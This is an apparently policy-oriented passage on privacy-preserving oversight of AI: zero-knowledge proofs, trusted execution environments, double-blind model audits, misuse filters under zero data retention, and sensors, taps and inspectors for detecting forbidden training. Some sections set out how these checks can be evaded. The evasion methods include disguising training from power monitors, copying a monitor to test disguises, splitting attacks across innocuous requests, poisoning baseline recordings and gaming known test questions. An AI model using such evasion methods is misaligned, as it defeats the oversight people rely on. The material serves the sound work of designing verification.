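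Abelson and colleagues accept that the design was a serious effort but object mainly to what it could become. A government could press Apple to add pictures of protesters to the list, to lower the threshold of thirty, or to search photos that the owner had never backed up, and none of these changes would take much engineering. The rule about two jurisdictions would not stop two friendly governments from submitting the same list. Users could not check the list either, since possessing the original images is a crime in many countries. Green Dam, a program that China required on new computers from 2009, had already set a bad precedent. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them.

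Abelson and colleagues also argue from cost. A wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 on average in 2020, partly because police need a warrant and must avoid recording irrelevant calls. At that price, tapping a million people would cost $119 billion, so police have to choose their targets even when the law is lax or judges are careless. Once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost nothing. They conclude that scanning everyone's devices is "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Their point about cost seems to be the most important one for AI, because software that can read and summarise text has made it cheap to search conversations as well as photos. Strong privacy protections could even make things worse if they led the public to accept searches it would have refused to let human readers carry out.

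Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. In a letter to Gardner, Apple (2023) said it could not scan photos in this way without endangering users' security and privacy, and asked how users could know that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Gardner argued that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images, and that finding them protects the victims' privacy. The Kansas Attorney General later complained that Apple reports far less of this material than other platforms. Gardner's point about victims is a good one, because every copy that stays online intrudes on their privacy, and the comparison should include that intrusion too.

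The objection applies less directly to chatbots. A phone holds notes and pictures that would otherwise never leave it, whereas a conversation with ChatGPT is already on a company's computers, where employees may be able to read it. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which detects misuse while protecting customers' data from exposure, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). Such a system reduces intrusion if it replaces human readers, but increases it if companies or governments extend it to people nobody monitored before, such as those who run models on their own laptops. Then the argument about phones applies in full.

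### Fixing the purpose in public code

Defenders of private monitoring can reply that engineers can limit what a system does. Abelson and colleagues themselves mention speed cameras that detect only speeding cars, and photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes. For a program that screens AI requests, the operator could publish the code, and the hardware could issue a signed certificate of which code it is running (an attestation). Widening the search would then require changing the code, and outsiders would notice. This answers much of the worry about secret expansion and lets people check what the monitoring does, which Apple's users could not have done.

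A program's code may not reveal its purpose. A short public program that compares messages with a list can search for anything, depending on the list. A list of the warning signs of a biological weapons project might have to stay secret, because publishing it would help people avoid detection or even build the weapon. If the program uses an AI model to recognise dangerous requests, what it flags depends on the model's weights, which outsiders cannot easily interpret.

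Full publication is also hard in practice. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit of one of Google's Gemini models in which some of Google's code was not open to inspection, and Google's own services both signed and verified the certificate. People who worried that Google might misuse the system would still have had to trust Google.

Lawmakers can also widen a purpose openly. The EU's rules on voluntary scanning began as a temporary measure, and Euronews' *Is the EU's 'Chat Control' the end of private messaging in Europe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers have extended them until 2028. In the talks on a permanent law, at least nine governments want to let companies look for new images and for adults grooming children, as well as for known images. Negotiators have provisionally dropped the original plan to scan encrypted messages, so expansion is not inevitable.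 But public code would only tell users that the search had widened, without giving them a vote on the change.

Officials who compare two measures should ask how easily each could be made more intrusive. A meter that records only how many hours a chip has worked would need new equipment to read anyone's conversations, while a scanner that already processes every conversation might become more intrusive with only a new list of what to look for.

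## Proving what a computer ran without revealing its data

Officials cannot misuse private data they never receive. Two technologies could let a verifier check what a computer did without seeing the data it worked on. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip can certify which program is running inside. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust than TEEs but far more computing power.

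### The warhead protocol

Most proofs reveal more than their conclusion. For instance, a mathematician would normally prove that a number is not prime by writing down its factors, which reveals them. In the 1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced proofs that reveal nothing beyond their conclusion, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) recount in a paper on nuclear weapons.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each needs to know that the other is handing over real ones, but neither can let foreigners see how its weapons work. Engineers had proposed a machine that measures the warhead in full but shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The host country would have to be sure that the machine leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the host, who would probably keep the machine between visits, had not rigged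 the light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston presented in 2012, suggested never recording the secret, so that the inspectors could look at all the data.

They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, he can be fairly confident that the bags held equal numbers too. He learns almost nothing about how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the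 buckets.

If the bags differ, Alice can cheat only by preparing a pair of buckets with the opposite difference and hoping that Bob leaves that pair until last. Her chance of success is one in ten, or one in a thousand if Bob insists on three rounds.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam passes through the object under test and reaches a bank of detectors on the other side. A second bank does the same for a reference warhead that both countries already accept as genuine. Beforehand, the host secretly sets each pair of matching detectors to the same random value. Each detector keeps only part of its neutron count, as a number from 0 to 7 that goes back to 0 after 7. Suppose a detector starts at 5 and the neutrons add 4. It then shows 1, because

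(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1.

An inspector who sees the 1 but does not know the starting value learns nothing about the warhead, because all eight starting values were equally likely. But if the matching detector behind the reference warhead also shows 1, the two objects probably let through the same number of neutrons at that point. The inspector repeats the comparison at hundreds of points. In computer simulations, the method detected a fake with 800 grams of plutonium missing and another with lead in place of the plutonium.

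In a later version, the host loads the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead, and the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. A host who has prepared one set to match a fake cannot know which object it will go behind. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. *Nature* published the protocol as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated with real detectors that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

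The protocol shows only that a warhead matches the reference. If the reference is a dummy, every matching dummy will pass, so the two countries need some other way to confirm that the reference is real. Proofs about AI models have the same limitation.

### Proofs about AI models

A developer can identify a model without publishing its weights by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if a single weight changes, unlike the image fingerprints in Apple's plan, which survived small edits. The developer publishes the fingerprint and can later prove that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular answer. The weights would stay secret, and users would know that they were getting the model that outside testers had examined, though not whether the tests were any good.

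Researchers also want to prove other facts, such as how much computation a developer used in training, which officials need to know to enforce a limit on training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on such proofs.

The main obstacle is speed. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that proving which model produced an answer slows inference by several orders of magnitude. With a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. But the methods are improving quickly. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had reduced the slowdown over the previous two years. Real-time proofs for the most advanced models now seem plausible within a few years.

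A verifier may not need a proof of every answer. Suppose a company gives 10 million answers a day and promises that they all come from the model that testers examined. After the company publishes a fingerprint of each answer, the verifier picks 100 at random and demands proofs for them. Even if each proof takes a thousand times as much computing as the answer did, the proofs add only 1% to the company's computing. If the company secretly uses another model for one answer in a thousand, the verifier has about a 10% chance of catching it in a day and about a 95% chance over a month. A legislator who wanted 95% detection and could wait a month might accept this check now rather than wait for faster proofs.

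Another option is to rerun a sample of requests and check whether the answers match. This takes much less computation than a proof, but whoever reruns them needs the requests and the weights, so it protects privacy only if it happens where nobody can see either. Reproducing the answers exactly is also difficult, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

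Neither method detects workloads that the operator never declared. A company could prove that every answer came from the right model while running a forbidden training job in another building. Enforcing a limit on training therefore also requires some way to account for every chip.

### How a chip certifies what it runs

A TEE avoids most of the cost of a proof because the verifier trusts the hardware. The chip keeps the protected memory closed to everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and switches off the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program. It also issues attestations, the signed certificates of which code is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe much the same sequence:

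1. The developers publish the program's source code. Anyone can build the program from it and compute the fingerprint.
2. When the protected machine starts, its hardware computes fingerprints of the software that it loads.
3. The machine creates a new encryption key inside the TEE. The chip signs this key and the fingerprints together, using a secret signing key that never leaves the chip.
4. The client, which is the user's own computer, checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with the published ones. If they differ, it sends nothing.
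5. If they match, the client encrypts its request so that only the program inside the TEE can read it.
6. Public logs keep the certificates and the changes to the code, so that an auditor can check months later what ran on a particular day.

The chip signs the encryption key along with the fingerprints because otherwise a dishonest operator could show the client a genuine certificate, supply a different key and read everything the client sent.

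A TEE adds little extra computing on recent hardware. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA of less than 5% for one of its AI chips. For most purposes, the important difference between a TEE and a zero-knowledge proof is therefore what the verifier has to trust. A zero-knowledge proof is reliable even if the prover built the computer, while a TEE's certificate can't be relied on if somebody has stolen the chip's signing key.

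### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Outside testers usually send their questions to an AI company's computers. The company could read the questions and train its next model to answer them well, so a good score might mean very little. The testers could avoid this by asking for the weights and running the model themselves, but hardly any company will hand over its most valuable secret.

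Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a way to test a model while the company keeps the model secret and the auditor keeps the test secret. The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. A TEE starts up and proves what it is running, then the company sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system, and releases a single overall result. It also publishes a certificate that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. When members of the public later use the model in another TEE, each answer can come with a certificate that it is from the model with that score.

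They tried it on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80 on the protected machine and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Much of that difference arose because their TEE had no AI chip. The same work cost $2.61 on a similar unprotected machine without one, so the protection itself slightly more than doubled the price. Memory was also short, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the full model. The TEE can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but a regulator should be cautious about accepting a test of one as a test of the other, because a dangerous ability could also be weaker in the compressed version.

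In August 2026 Google let outsiders test a commercial model in this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the usual problem with testing to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditing group, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested it on its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the weights. OpenMined, whose software ran the tests, had helped Anthropic and the British government's AI institute try the method in 2024, but only with an old public model and public data, which did not need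 protecting.

Each side also had to contribute code that it didn't want the other to read. The designers planned to divide the code into small pieces and let the owner black out the sensitive ones. A blacked-out piece could call only functions on an agreed list, none of which could reach the network. An auditor could then approve the piece without reading it, because the code couldn't leak the questions. With Gemini, doing this in full proved too much work, and AVERI accepted that some of the code would go unchecked.

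The pilot is good evidence that this kind of audit can work on a model that fits on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, a setup the group plans to try next. The group found that legal agreements and code review cost more than the computing. The public learned little about Gemini, since AVERI reported its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score.

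An audit in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could pass the least restrictive means test even on its strict reading. It intrudes less than giving an inspector a copy of the weights, and for a fixed set of questions it should work at least as well. It should also work better than sending the questions to the company, because the company can't prepare for them. An inspector with the weights could still go beyond any agreed test by following up an odd answer or retraining the model to uncover anything hidden. If a regulator needs that freedom, the two measures are not equally effective, and the regulator has to decide how much the freedom is worth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the science of testing AI models is still immature, so even a perfectly secure test may fail to establish what officials want to know.

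### Private inference

The same hardware can hide users' requests from the company that answers them, which is called private inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a general design in which the user should have the equivalent of an encrypted line to the model that nobody else can read, including the owner of the computers. The user should also be able to check that the program does not save or copy the request, or use it for anything except producing an answer. Without that check, the user would have to take the AI company's word that the data is safe.

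Computing entirely on encrypted data would remove the need for a TEE, but according to the white paper, the known methods are too slow for large models. The chip therefore has to decrypt the request and the weights before using them. Since requests pass between a general processor and separate AI chips, the protection has to cover the AI chips too. Some newer AI chips can decrypt data internally. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the weights of the most dangerous models could stay inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even their owner could not copy them. That would reduce the risk of an inspector leaking them.

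Deployment is at an early stage. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises the white paper for offering only a high-level overview, and Google's Private AI Compute for being difficult to verify because its software is closed. Google replies in its account of the system that an outside auditor has approved the design, and that it plans to let outsiders verify more. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI presented its version at a conference in September 2026 and began trials with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the product as in alpha, with no price yet.

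### Checking for misuse without reading

If a company can't read requests, its staff can't look for people planning an attack. It can run an automatic filter inside the TEE, but a filter that examines one request at a time is easy to evade. Someone preparing a cyberattack can split the work into steps that each look like ordinary research, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. The filter needs a record of earlier requests to detect the pattern. But many business customers have paid for zero data retention, an agreement that the company will not store their requests or the answers.

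In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with this conflict differently. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing so that it could keep offering zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works. The data stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's key can unlock. Automatic systems search it for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it seems, but its staff never see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the relevant material to appeal. The exception is images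 that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report such material. The system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT users.

Anthropic took a similar step in September. Under a scheme abbreviated EFS, customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automatic alerts go straight to them without Anthropic's staff reading anything, according to 凤凰网. Since two competitors now offer businesses something similar, a government would find it hard to argue that human readers are the only way to find misuse.

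But a filter is probably less effective when no person can read what it flags. Suppose 10,000 companies use such a service, one of them is planning an attack, and the filter wrongly flags one innocent company in a thousand. If it also catches the guilty one, the provider receives about eleven alerts. A human reader could probably clear most of the innocent companies in an afternoon. A provider that sees only a category and a severity must suspend all eleven, ignore some of them, or ask for evidence. An innocent hospital might then have to hand over patients' records to regain access. Even so, requiring ten innocent companies to reveal a few records is much less intrusive than letting the provider store everything from all 10,000.

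Who receives the alert also matters. If an employee is misusing the company's account, the employer can investigate better than OpenAI can. If the customer itself is the culprit, alerting it reveals that someone has noticed. The provider can still cut off access, but the culprit may go elsewhere, and the police would have little evidence.

Customers also need to know what the filter looks for. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes a compromise called "ZDR-lite", in which an open model inside a TEE reads the requests and the AI company can prove limits on what it monitors for. This would protect against secret expansion of the monitoring better than a written promise. But attackers invent new tricks all the time, so the filter needs frequent updates, which are awkward because any change to the code also changes its fingerprint. The filter falls behind if outsiders review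 every update, but the certificate no longer protects clients who accept updates without review. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems.

### The leaks of November 2026

Several smaller companies already sell private inference, and Miller describes serious failures at some of them in November 2026. HD Moore, a security researcher, had put fake secrets into requests to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. After Moore's findings, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in TEEs. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker had got in through a monitoring system outside the TEE.

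Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited two flaws in the software of NEAR AI, another provider, and ran malicious code inside the protected machine. The TEE hardware was working properly, but it could not prevent this because it was designed to run the published code, which contained the flaws.

Anyone could have found the problem at NEAR AI beforehand. The makers of an app for the service had reviewed dozens of versions of the service's software since July. In August they warned that some of its controls had no password, but they missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. At a third company, Venice, volunteers reviewed the code four times without noticing a weakness that would let an insider read users' answers. Miller did one of those reviews. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on, and of no provider that pays outsiders to report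 flaws in it.

These cases are a poor guide to how a large company's system would perform, because all the providers that use TEEs together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, and OpenAI can afford much better engineers. But the cases do show that publishing code and hoping volunteers will read it is not enough. A government that relied on TEEs in place of inspectors would need to pay professional auditors and require clients to refuse any machine in developer mode. It should also compare these failures with those at ordinary providers, where an employee does not need to defeat a TEE to read customers' requests, and an intruder may not need to either.

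### What people still have to trust

Even with flawless code, a TEE's security depends on the company that made the chip. If the maker builds in a secret way to read the protected memory, or loses control of its keys, the certificates are unreliable. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that people can choose which certificate to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If chips from three makers each have an independent 5% chance of being insecure, the chance that all three certificates are unreliable is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one chip exposes the model or the questions is about 14%. An auditor worried mainly about a rigged result would therefore prefer to use all three, while a company worried mainly about theft would prefer one.

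Physical possession is a more serious problem, because the operator being checked usually has the chips in its own building. Current TEEs protect well against software attacks but offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment and time alone with the machine, as the AViD workshop's organisers acknowledge. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count security features in AI chips as only one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as outside sensors and whistleblowers. The researchers think that chips could eventually provide the most detailed evidence, but expect determined cheats to get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

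A TEE also leaves some information visible. Cohere's *Security Model*, in which the AI company lists the remaining risks of its service, notes that outsiders may observe when a customer sends requests, how large they are and which model receives them. This is usually a minor intrusion, but a burst of requests from a law firm the night before a merger could hint at the deal.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might cheat. A domestic AI company that broke open its own chips would need several engineers to keep quiet and would risk prosecution, so a TEE may already be good enough for checking such a company. A TEE is not enough on its own for an agreement between rival states. In that case, inspectors could put the chips in sealed cabinets that record any attempt to open them, then visit occasionally to check the seals. Entering the building would itself be an intrusion, but the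 inspectors would not need to read any of the data.

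## Checking data centres for forbidden training

Proofs and certificates cover only the work that an operator declares, so Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier must first confirm that the operator described the declared work truthfully and that the rules permit it. The verifier must then rule out undeclared work, whether on spare capacity in known data centres or on unreported chips. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, so a university laboratory with a few dozen chips falls outside their scheme.

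Engineers have proposed five main methods, listed here roughly from the least to the most intrusive:

| Method | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical sensors | Whether a chip's use of current fits the permitted work | Weights, code and everything users write |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of the traffic between computers | The traffic itself |
| Re-running a sample | Whether sampled jobs match the operator's description | The content of the jobs, if the room is secure |
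| Secure devices attached to chips | Whether each chip followed agreed rules | Everything else, unless someone changes the rules |
| Resident inspectors | How many chips there are, who enters and how the cables run | Digital data, unless the inspectors may read it |

The order is only rough, because each method can be more or less intrusive. For example, an inspector who only counts chips learns less about anyone's work than a badly designed network tap would reveal.

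### Electrical sensors

Training and inference make the current a chip draws vary in different patterns. An engineer can record these patterns without opening the chip or logging in to it, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a power cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from an AI chip that was idle, training a model or running inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. A verifier using this method does not need examples of every possible disguise for forbidden training, which would be necessary to teach a program to recognise that training directly.

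The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised it with one of five methods. In a second test, which was closer to real monitoring, the model analysed the current continuously while episodes of training took place between periods of declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

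The monitor missed none of the 188 attempts, so the true miss rate for episodes like these is probably below 2%, which would satisfy a law requiring 95% detection. But Kimpson chose the disguises in advance. A government that wanted to cheat could build a copy of the monitor and try new disguises until one worked.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is also a high rate for a large data centre. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, or one every three seconds. The verifier could probably cope by ignoring isolated alarms. A forbidden run on 1,000 of the chips should set off about 1,000 alarms within seconds of each other, which would be easy to notice. Forbidden runs would be harder to notice if false alarms also came in bursts, for example after a software update that changed how every chip used power. A single false alarm is too little evidence to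 estimate how often that would happen.

The method relies on a good recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson tested two ways the recording can go wrong. If it is incomplete, false alarms make the problem obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor treats training as normal from then on. It can miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so the verifier sees what an honest operator's data centre would produce.

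The verifier therefore needs to know what the chip was doing during the recording. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that identifying workloads from power use would be difficult against a government determined to cheat, but more feasible if the verifier could briefly see the code, because it could then label the recordings correctly. An inspector could watch the operator load the permitted programs on a few chips for a day. That would be a small intrusion compared with reading everyone's data for years, and it would address the most serious weakness that Kimpson found.

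*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) took a similar approach with more kinds of work. The researchers clamped a coil around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a chip for large AI models. They recorded 17 models during inference and under three training methods, with ten runs for each combination of model and training method. They added 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, and 680 recordings of attempts at disguise. The non-AI workloads matter because real data centres also run ordinary programs such as physics simulations, and a monitor that can identify only idling and inference might flag all of them.

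The study's title suggests that electrical signals may reveal more than whether a chip is training. If a recording can identify which model a company is running, it contains a trade secret, though not users' conversations. A sensor could avoid most of this intrusion by analysing the current locally and sending the verifier only an alarm.

Kimpson's monitor is most useful in a data centre whose operator has promised to do no training at all. It is less useful where the law forbids only training runs above a certain size, because the current in one cable does not show how many other chips are working on the same job.

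### Network taps and speed limits

A verifier can look at the traffic between chips to find out how they work together. When thousands of chips train a model, they constantly send each other large updates to the weights. Chips that answer users' requests mostly exchange text, which takes up far less space.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. That traffic could include a company's model weights and its customers' conversations, so giving a verifier the copy could expose both. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes sending the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic, and the verifier can use the fingerprints to detect any later changes to it.

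Fingerprints alone do not show whether the work was legal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops a similar method, meant to let an operator prove that no undeclared workloads ran, using evidence the operator could not have tampered with. It leaves others to decide which workloads to allow and to check that declared workloads comply.

A simpler option is to limit how much data the chips can exchange. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry the text of requests and answers, but not the updates that groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. The verifier would have to check the cables from time to time but would not need access to any code.

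This method may intrude least on privacy, but it restricts what operators can do with their own chips. Scientists might be unable to run a large climate model across the whole data centre, for example. It is also unclear how well a speed limit would work alone, because some newer training methods require much less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that cheap restrictions of this kind might hardly slow training unless verifiers also used more demanding checks.

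### Re-running a sample of declared work

One such check is to re-run a sample of the declared work. Cankaya's design does this without exposing the data:

1. Taps send the verifier fingerprints of all the traffic, and the operator stores the originals.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random and asks the operator to account for them.
3. The operator brings the matching originals into a sealed room in the same building, where the computers have no connection to the outside.
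4. Those computers confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, then run the declared program again to see whether it produces the same traffic.
5. Only an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand leaves the room, such as "all sampled jobs were inference from approved models".

Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. As with sampled proofs, a few random checks can deter cheating across millions of jobs a day.

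Cankaya assumes that the two sides are rival governments and that neither trusts the other's chips. The taps would be simple devices from several suppliers, which compute the same fingerprints separately and compare them. Several computers in the sealed room would also repeat the work. This avoids the reliance on one chip maker that a trusted execution environment requires. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but call such a data centre "a tall order".

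Checking a sample shows that the declared jobs are genuine, but the verifier must also show that they account for nearly all of the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 2 million. If the verifier can account for 95% of the time, 360,000 chip-hours a month remain unexplained, and an operator could finish the run in about six months. If the verifier can account for 99%, only 72,000 remain, and the same run would take more than two years. Baker and colleagues would estimate total chip use with power meters and other sensors, so better sensors can leave less time for cheating without revealing more about users.

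How accurate the verifier needs to be also depends on what happens to cheats. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost a government twenty times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% should deter it. In that case 95% detection would be much more than the goal requires, and a government could not use the last few percentage points to justify reading everything. The rule is much less reassuring if a government believes that one secret training run would give it a permanent military advantage, because *G* is then enormous.

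Deterrence also fails if a cheat can blame every discrepancy on a fault. But faults do happen. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the job's result will then not match when the verifier repeats it. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, which must conclude that the cause was either error or malice. This suits the least restrictive means test, because the verifier sees sensitive details only when milder checks have failed to explain a mismatch.

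The main danger of Cankaya's design is how much it records. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every job, because a verifier could then, in principle, check for any violation, and the rules could change without new hardware. That flexibility is useful to negotiators, but it could also let a government later search the same records for forbidden opinions.

### Secure devices attached to the chips

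A more ambitious idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), is to attach a small secure computer to every AI chip. The computer sits with the chip inside a protective case and checks that the chip follows agreed rules. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or prevent the chip from connecting to too many others. If somebody tries to open the case, the device could destroy the chip.

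The verifier could learn as little as "this chip obeyed the rules". Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Rival governments would need to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexHEG, suggest that each bloc could supply its own secure processor, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. They also want inspectors in the factories. A random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, would go to laboratories to be examined in detail. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the laboratories would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. For 5,000 devices, enough for a fairly large training run, the chance would be more than 99%. The same sampling could therefore be adequate against forbidden training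 but almost useless against theft, because Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance of picking a single device would be only one in a thousand.

FlexHEG devices can disable a chip as well as report on it, so whoever controls their rules might be able to shut down a rival country's AI industry or a newspaper's chips. Sensors don't raise this concern. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. With that safeguard, the devices might still be less intrusive than having people read workloads, but a sensor that can only raise an alarm is less restrictive than the devices if it works well enough.

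### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors can count chips, install security cameras and check that no chips leave the building, all without reading any data. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately, whereas most of the other methods need years of research. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, so low-tech inspections would matter most if countries needed an agreement soon.

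Even with better technology, data centres would still need inspectors. Cankaya's system depends on continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and whether anyone has moved the cables. Guards from different countries might also watch each other, since an inspector could be a spy. But all of these people would be watching equipment and a few hundred staff, so they would have no reason to open a customer's file.

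If governments had neither inspectors nor working sensors, they would probably have to use a harsher measure. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might object to a network tap in the data centre, but it would lose far more if the data centre closed.

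### Six layers

Since every method has weaknesses, most designs combine several. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps outside the chips;
- electrical and other physical sensors;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

Each of the six layers, when complete, is meant to be enough to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) groups the options into four similar categories: human audits, software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treats them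 as complementary.

Combining technical methods with human ones has an advantage over combining two sensors, because a disguise might hide a forbidden training run from both a power meter and a network tap, but the engineer who designed it would still know about the run. Suppose that 50 people know about the run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64%. A government that can threaten their families could reduce that chance to almost nothing, which is why Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

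The human layers are closer to being ready, but they are not always milder. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might make interviews more effective, but warn that governments could abuse it. Forcing an engineer to take a lie detector test seems more intrusive than clamping a coil around a cable. Under the least restrictive means test, officials should therefore start with the mildest combination of layers that is likely to catch enough violations, and add harsher ones only where that combination gives them reason for suspicion.

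### From prototypes to a working system

Engineers have begun to build these systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August report for TIME, described them as a small group. One company involved is Amodo, a hardware firm that also hosted the H200 chip in the study of 17 models. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to server racks with an earlier NVIDIA chip, the H100. A government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

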